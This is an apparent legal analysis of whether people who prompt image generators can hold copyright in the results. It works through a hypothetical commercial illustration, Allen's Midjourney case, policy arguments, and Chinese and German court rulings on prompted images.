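Suppose a coffee company hires a freelance designer to make a picture for its bags. The designer prompts an image generator 80 times for a fox in a yellow raincoat and chooses one result. She then repairs a paw, warms the colors and paints in a patterned coffee cup. A rival prints the same fox on its own bags.

The company's position would depend on how courts treat the designer's prompts:

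| | If only her edits count | If prompting can make her an author |
|---|---|---|
| What copyright covers | The cup, and perhaps other edits | What she contributed by prompting, possibly the whole picture, plus her edits |
| What the company must prove | That the rival copied her edits | That the rival copied expression she authored |
| Most useful evidence | The picture before and after editing | Her prompts, settings and rejected images |
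| What the rival may do | Use the generated fox without the cup | Make its own fox in a raincoat |

Suppose a company sells bags printed with an AI-generated fox, to which an artist has added a cup, and a rival copies the design. If copyright covers only the artist's edits, the rival can remove the cup and keep the fox. The company might win a lawsuit over the rival's first batch of bags and still face a nearly identical bag a month later.

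The second column covers more than one possible ruling. If Judge Martínez held that Allen authored the whole Midjourney Output, the company would argue that 80 prompts were enough too, and the rival would point out that Allen wrote 624. If he protected only the details that Allen could trace to his own words, the company would need the designer's records, which she may not have kept unless the contract required it. In either case, anyone could still use the idea of a fox in a raincoat, and the company would have no claim against a rival who created a similar fox independently.

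Brooks (2026) warns in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* that businesses without copyright in their marketing images may be unable to keep them exclusive, may struggle to enforce licenses, and may get less for the images when they sell the company. Brooks recommends contracts that settle who owns AI output, who bears the risk that it has no copyright, and what the designer must disclose. The coffee company should also have the designer assign it any copyright in writing, because a freelancer otherwise usually keeps the copyright. It could also require her to promise not to sell the fox to anyone else.

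Brooks concludes that certainty about ownership now comes mainly from contracts. This is true between the company and its designer, and the company can demand a refund if the fox turns out to be unprotected. But the contract won't stop the rival, or anyone else who didn't sign it, from printing the fox. Reed Smith's *DOJ files SCOTUS brief opposing Thaler's bid* points out that the parties also can't agree that the program is an author and buy its rights.

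Trademark law may be the company's best protection, because a trademark doesn't need an author. If customers associate the fox with the company's coffee, the company can stop a rival from confusing them with a similar fox. This wouldn't help Allen much, because he sells the picture itself.

A ruling could matter more for software than for pictures. Guadamuz cites Google's report that AI generates 75 percent of its new code, and argues that if AI output has no copyright, much of a very profitable industry is in the public domain. That probably overstates the danger, because on the Office's view firms would keep the copyright in code their programmers wrote or creatively rewrote, and many firms keep their source code secret anyway. Open-source projects are more exposed, because they publish their code and use copyright to enforce their license terms. A decision about Allen's picture would not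 settle the status of AI-generated code, but a broad holding that prompts convey only ideas would be hard to limit to art.

### Infringement suits in which defendants point to AI

No American court appears to have ruled on an infringement claim over a picture made mainly by prompting, though such a dispute could easily have settled or gone unnoticed. The closest decision is about an ordinary photograph.

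Nick Vedros photographed a dog with its front paws on a scale for a dog food advertisement. Sterling Group, which sells puppies, used the photograph above a blog article about canine obesity. It claimed fair use, arguing in part that the photograph had no real commercial value because AI could have produced something similar. Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for* reports that Chief Judge Matthew Brann of a Pennsylvania federal court ruled for Vedros on May 14, 2026. Brann observed that, by Sterling's logic, copyright would protect only works that no person or machine could recreate.

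Brann also noted that using generative AI would have affected Vedros's copyright, but that nobody had accused him of it, according to PetaPixel's *‘AI Could Have Made It,’ Blogger Claims After Photographer Sues* (2026). Future defendants have an obvious reason to ask whether the plaintiff used AI. An illustrator who sues a copyist may have to hand over sketches and working files, and one who secretly used AI could lose much of the claim. Illustrators who never used AI would have to answer the same questions, so they now have a reason to keep evidence of how they work.

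Midjourney has already sought information of this kind. When Disney and other film studios sued it over images of their characters, it asked for documents about their own use of generative AI. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* reports that the court thought such documents might be relevant to the market for the studios' works, industry custom, and whether the studios had themselves behaved improperly. These arguments concern Midjourney's liability for copying, and none requires a court to decide whether the studios' works had human authors. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* also reports that the court found documents about AI not intended for consumers irrelevant, or not relevant enough to justify the burden of producing them.

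### Whether prompted images need copyright

Allen argues that artists will avoid using AI if they can't protect what they make with it, but so far they haven't. *Brief of Amici Curiae*, filed in support of Thaler by Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and other law professors, cites a 2025 survey by the audio company Wondercraft. More than 80 percent of Wondercraft's users had brought AI into their creative work, and nearly 40 percent used it throughout entire projects. Customers of an AI company aren't typical artists, but they were using AI about two years after the Office published its guidance, so the lack of copyright evidently didn't deter them.

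The professors also write that copyright industries contributed $3.37 trillion to the American economy in 2023 and employed about 21 million people. Those industries grew under a rule that required human authors. The figures are good evidence that copyright matters to the economy, but not that prompted images need copyright protection.

The incentive argument is more convincing for expensive projects. A studio may hesitate to spend a year generating and refining thousands of shots if a competitor can reuse them. The studio would still have copyright in a human-written script and in creative editing, so the competitor could not reissue the film. But the competitor could take individual shots, which might be enough to discourage investment in some projects.

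The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (2025) drew on more than 10,000 public comments, about half of which addressed copyrightability. Some commenters thought protecting AI output would benefit the public by leading to more creative works. Others feared that a large volume of AI output would weaken people's incentive to create. The Office recommended no change in the law.

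According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), the Office reasoned that AI developers already have patents, copyright in their software, trade secrets, funding and the advantage of being first. That is a good argument that companies like Midjourney don't need copyright in generated images as an incentive, but none of those things rewards a customer for making a picture. A better argument for customers is that most generated images take so little time and money that their makers have hardly any investment to recover, although Allen's estimated 114 hours are unusual.

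The Office was also concerned about human authors and the value of their work to society. Denying copyright to AI images has mixed effects on these authors. Businesses that will accept any picture can use generated ones for free, which takes work away from illustrators. But a business has a reason to hire a person if it wants exclusive rights to a picture, and illustrators would lose that advantage if prompted images received full copyright.

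Creative organizations have different interests here because writers mostly compete with AI output, while studios also expect to own some of it. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, has opposed copyright for AI-generated material. The Motion Picture Association, which represents major studios, told the Copyright Office in 2023 that the Office's approach risked becoming too inflexible for films made with AI tools.

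Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues argue that unclear rules discourage investment and particularly hurt small businesses. Allen makes a similar point in his complaint, quoting a writer who was troubled that nobody had said who owns the picture. The Office has given a clear answer, which artists may dislike, that nobody owns the part Midjourney generated. A ruling for Allen could make the law less certain at first, because courts would have to work out how much prompting is enough for copyright.

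The professors' argument about disability is harder to dismiss. IPWatchdog reports that they cited Sean Aaberg, an image designer who used generative AI to continue his career after a stroke. The Office registered a recording by the country singer Randy Travis, whose label used AI to recreate his voice after a stroke had limited his speech. But someone who can no longer draw may have to express every visual choice in words. A ruling that words can never make a person an image's author would deny that artist copyright, however detailed the instructions were.

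The professors suggest treating AI output like work that an employee makes for an employer, and they argue that AI itself could count as an author when it does most of the work. These proposals would not suit Allen well, because his case depends on Midjourney being a tool that contributed no creativity of its own. He accepts in his complaint that an image should have no copyright if an AI system writes its own prompt.

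Opponents of protection worry that it would create too many copyright claims. If choosing an image were enough, Allen could automatically have had a copyright in each of his roughly 2,500 images that he liked. But many copyrights need not lead to many lawsuits, since people take huge numbers of phone photos and almost never sue over them. Independent creation is also a complete defense to infringement.

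One person can generate thousands of images in a few days, post them online, and accuse illustrators of copying if their work resembles any of the images. An innocent illustrator should win, but may have to pay a lawyer first. This risk seems a better reason for caution than the number of copyrights alone, and it supports requiring claimants to show which details they contributed.

### Proposed legislation

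The Office also considered a separate right for AI-generated content, perhaps with weaker protection than copyright. It concluded that nobody had made the case for one, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Government Report Addresses Copyrightability of AI Works*.

Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Perlmutter testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 12, 2026 and stressed that legislation on deepfakes, realistic AI imitations of people, was urgent. The best-known deepfake bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give people rights over digital copies of their voices and likenesses. As introduced in 2025, it did not address who counts as the author of a picture made by prompting an AI.

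Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues cite a 2025 Arkansas law that generally makes the person who gives an AI tool its instructions the owner of what it produces. This could help settle a dispute between a business and its designer over who owns a picture. The law probably can't give either of them the right to stop a stranger from copying the picture, because federal law overrides state rights that are equivalent to copyright.

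## How courts in other countries have treated prompted images

Chinese courts have ruled several times since 2023 on whether a person who prompts an image generator is the author of the picture, and a German court ruled on the same question in February 2026. Each court applied its own country's copyright statute, and none of the rulings binds an American court. But several of the judges had the text of the claimant's prompts, which Judge Martínez does not have.

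### *Li v. Liu*

The best-known ruling is the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023). Li used Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman in evening light and posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu with the label "AI illustration". Liu illustrated an online poem with the picture, which no longer had the watermark showing Li's user number. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

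Li gave the court a video repeating the steps used to make the picture. Li had downloaded two models that other people had shared, typed in the prompts, and set the picture's height, the guidance strength and the seed. After the first picture appeared, Li changed the weight of one model, then the seed by one, and then added nine words and phrases such as "shy" and "cool pose". Liu had copied the fourth picture.

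*Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image for the first time* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) reports that the plaintiff, Li, used more than 150 prompts. That figure counts single words and phrases, while Allen's 624 counts separate rounds of prompting. Only about 35 of Li's terms describe what the picture should show. The rest name things to keep out, such as missing fingers and blurriness, and Li had copied nearly all of those from an online forum.

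Chinese law protects original intellectual achievements in literature, art and science that take a certain form. The court accepted that Stable Diffusion had basically drawn the lines and colors. It still held that Li had designed the figure through the prompts and the layout through the settings, and that the later changes reflected Li's taste and judgment. It added that the more specifically a user describes a picture's elements and composition, the more the picture expresses the user's personality.

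The finding about layout is doubtful. The picture's proportions affect how much of a person fits in the frame, but the other settings don't let a user decide where that person stands or how she turns her head.

The court also considered the comparison with a commissioned artist, on which the U.S. Copyright Office relies, and reached the opposite conclusion. It reasoned that a painter has a will of his own and puts his own choices into the picture, while an AI model has no will, so only the user makes an intellectual contribution. But as in Allen's case, the lack of a rival author doesn't show that the details of the picture came from the user.

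Liu had to apologize and pay 500 yuan, or about $70, the lowest sum the statute allows. Liu mainly argued that Li's rights were uncertain and that AI pictures sell for very little, so the judges heard little argument against protecting such pictures in principle. The court later put the case first in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), its collection of typical AI cases. Such collections guide other judges but don't bind them, according to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*.

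### Later Chinese rulings

Two courts in Jiangsu province reached opposite results in March 2025. In the first case, the plaintiff, Lin, used Midjourney to make a picture of half a heart standing in the water in front of a city, its reflection completing the heart. Lin refined the picture in Photoshop and registered the copyright in China. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that an inflatable model company and a real estate company posted very similar images. The real estate company also built an installation based on the picture, according to *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection* (China IP Law Update). The Changshu People's Court ruled that copyright protected Lin's picture.

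On March 19, the Zhangjiagang People's Court refused copyright protection to three Midjourney images of butterfly-shaped children's chairs with a jelly-like texture. China Law Insight calls it the first Chinese refusal for AI-generated pictures. The plaintiff, Feng, had made the images and posted them with her prompts, hoping to interest furniture makers (Technology's Legal Edge, *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright*, 2025). After licensing talks failed, the defendants put similar prompts into Midjourney, refined the results and made chairs from them. Feng asked for 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), but the court awarded her nothing.

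The judge asked Feng to repeat her process, and the same prompts produced completely different pictures, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright*. PYMNTS reports that the court found too little original human input and pointed to the randomness of the program's output. Feng's prompt was very short, naming the kind of chair, its shape, two textures and a light background.

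The Beijing Internet Court later refused a copyright claim too, in a decision announced on September 16, 2025. A content creator named Zhou had made an image called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant", presumably with Midjourney, while working with a technology company that later used it in promotions. The company said both sides had worked on the prompts. Zhou had no records of the original process and offered a re-creation made during the lawsuit. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, Zhou had used a feature that writes a description of a finished image, so the resulting text was not the original prompt. The court ruled for the company, and Zhou lost an appeal.

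The cat pendant decision is consistent with *Li v. Liu*, because Li could run the original prompts and settings again and get the disputed picture. Commenting on the cat pendant decision, Judge Wang Yanjie said that claimants could offer as evidence their prompts, sketches and records of what they selected and changed, and advised creators to keep such records as they work.

In November 2025, a Shanghai court ruled against a plaintiff who claimed copyright in six sets of Midjourney prompts as literary works. The plaintiff made the claim after finding that another account had entered the same text and generated similar images, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026). Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Intellectual Property 2026* that the court regarded unstructured, list-like prompts as ideas. That reasoning is in tension with *Li v. Liu*,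 where the prompts were also a list of words and phrases. If such a list contains only ideas, Li's authorship has to rest on the settings, the revisions and the choice of the final picture.

Li and colleagues also describe a shift toward stricter standards. According to the same guide, courts were relatively liberal in 2023 and 2024 and have been stricter since. The rulings fit that account, but the claimants' evidence also got weaker. Among the claimants, Li had the original prompts and settings, Feng had prompts that did not reproduce her pictures, and Zhou had no original prompts.

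China's Supreme People's Court deliberately left the question open in its September 2026 opinion on AI disputes. Judge Li Jian, who heads its intellectual property division, said views had been too divided, as Meng Yaxu (2026) reports in *最高法发布重要《意见》*. The court plans to guide lower courts through reference cases until it has more experience, according to the *People's Court Daily* (2026).

The opinion's drafters also said that no country had yet legislated on whether AI-generated content can be copyrighted, according to An Ranran (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*. This seems to overlook Britain, which created a category of "computer-generated works" in 1988.

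### The Munich logos

The Munich local court (AG München) gave the most detailed decision on what prompts contribute in *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen*, on February 13, 2026. A man had generated three logos for his website, and an acquaintance copied them onto his own site. The two had argued before about whether AI output could be copyrighted, and the judge suspected that they had gone to court partly out of academic interest. The plaintiff wanted the logos taken down and did not ask for damages.

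The judge applied the European Union's definition of a work, which must be its author's own intellectual creation and reflect the author's personality through free and creative choices. Prompting can meet this standard, but only if the prompts' creative elements "dominate the output", in the English wording of the law firm Hogan Lovells, so that the whole counts as the user's original creation. Choosing one result from several is not enough, and neither is giving general, open-ended instructions, even many of them. The person claiming copyright has the burden of proof.

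The first logo showed a book floating in front of a laptop. The plaintiff's two-line prompt asked for a simple but unusual logo for a website about legal texts, so the judge easily rejected the copyright claim.

The second logo, an envelope in front of a building with columns, came from a 1,700-character prompt that the plaintiff had carefully written and tested. The judge found most of the prompt too general to determine how the logo would look. It called for a "modern, minimal" design and let the program choose waves, rays, circles or other shapes. It specified an exact shade of navy blue, but let the program add other colors if they suited the design. The judge compared the prompt to a written order to a human designer.

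The third logo is closer to Allen's case because the plaintiff kept revising it. He asked for a handshake combined with a bell and picked one of four results. He then asked for one hand to have darker skin and a suit sleeve, the other to be lighter and more feminine, and the bell to "look more artistic". The judge called these instructions mostly technical or open-ended and found that they only slightly influenced features the program had already created.

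The judge seems right about the bell, since the plaintiff left the program to work out what "artistic" meant. The hands are a harder case because the plaintiff decided which hand would have which skin color and which would wear the sleeve, to represent diversity, and those decisions are visible in the logo. They may be too few to make him the author of the whole logo, but they were more than technical.

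### Different ways of testing control

In Beijing, Li changed individual prompts and settings in front of the judges and got different pictures, which showed that the user's input affects the image. In Zhangjiagang, Feng got different pictures from the same prompts, which showed that the words alone don't determine the image. Both are true of most image generators, so the rulings depended heavily on which one each court considered important.

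Neither the Beijing test nor the Zhangjiagang test is a good test of authorship. Almost any prompt would pass the Beijing test, since replacing "owl" with "tractor" changes the picture completely. A user could pass the Zhangjiagang test just by writing down the seed. The Munich judge used a better method, reading the prompts and looking for creative decisions that had shaped the result. This method is also the closest to what American law requires, although an American court could protect the parts Allen authored even if they did not dominate the picture.

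Some Chinese scholars want a stricter test than the one in *Li v. Liu*. In *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护* (2025), Zhang Jinping objects to the courts' comparison with photography, because a camera records a scene mechanically while a generator transforms the user's conception on its own. Zhang would require a conception the author could already visualize, enough control to make that conception an effective cause of the final expression, and records of the process. In *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (2026), Wan Yong and Li Yalan add that elaborate instructions don't necessarily make the result original. They would examine the machine's contribution because it can weaken the causal link between what a person does and what appears in the picture.

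Later editing does not seem to have decided any of these cases. Lin used Photoshop, but according to Cao Bo's *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径* (2026), the Changshu court followed the reasoning of *Li v. Liu*. The *Li v. Liu* judgment describes no editing after the picture was generated. Material written beforehand can matter more. According to Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying*, a Guangzhou court convicted two people of reselling AI-generated short dramas whose makers had supplied original scripts and plot outlines as well as prompts. Allen had no script or drawing prepared beforehand.

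### Allen's picture under each approach

How Allen would fare with the Midjourney Output depends on the court and on whether he disclosed his prompts. These are estimates, since no foreign court has considered his picture:

| Ruling | If he kept his prompts undisclosed | If he produced them |
|---|---|---|
| *Li v. Liu* | Uncertain | Very likely protected |
| Half heart | Uncertain | Probably protected |
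| Butterfly chairs | Probably refused | Probably refused, unless he could reproduce the image |
| Cat pendant | Very likely refused | Probably protected |
| Munich logos | Very likely refused | Probably refused |

Allen went through 624 rounds of prompting, while Li's video shows four pictures, and the kinds of instruction Allen lists are much the same as Li's. If Allen's actual prompts matched his description of them, a court that followed *Li v. Liu* would have little reason to treat him worse than Li. The half-heart case is closest to Allen's in method, because Lin also used Midjourney and then Photoshop.

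The cat pendant ruling would be the more relevant ruling if Allen withheld his prompts. He has a better case than Zhou, since he supplied the Midjourney Output and a general account of his process, and nobody claims to have written the prompts with him. But the Beijing Internet Court now expects claimants to explain the content of their instructions and submit evidence, and a list of topics is a poor substitute. Allen could probably fix this, unlike Zhou, because he said he was withholding his prompts, not that he had lost them.

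Allen would have difficulty under the Zhangjiagang court's approach even with full disclosure. To reproduce the picture, he would need version 2 of Midjourney and the right seed, and because he used the variations feature, the prompt text alone probably would not be enough. The judge might still conclude that Allen contributed more than Feng did, because his process was much longer.

A Munich court would give no weight to Allen's 114 hours or to his choice of one image from four. He would have to point to passages in his prompts that shaped the picture as a whole. Opera singers in space helmets are a more distinctive idea than a handshake and a bell, so he might do better than the man in the logo case. But unless he also specified the poses, the arrangement of the figures and the light, the judge would probably find that Midjourney had made most of the creative decisions.

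Either side could still cite these rulings to Judge Martínez as persuasive authority. Allen could use *Li v. Liu* to answer the comparison with a commissioned artist, and the Copyright Office could use the Munich decision to support that comparison. The Office could not have cited the Munich decision in its January 2026 brief, which it filed four weeks before the ruling.

The foreign rulings would matter more directly if someone copied Allen's picture in China or Germany. Both countries and the United States belong to the Berne Convention, a treaty under which each country protects foreign works according to its own law, whether or not those works have copyright at home. Allen could therefore lose in Colorado and still sue a copyist in Beijing, but he would probably have to show the court his prompts.
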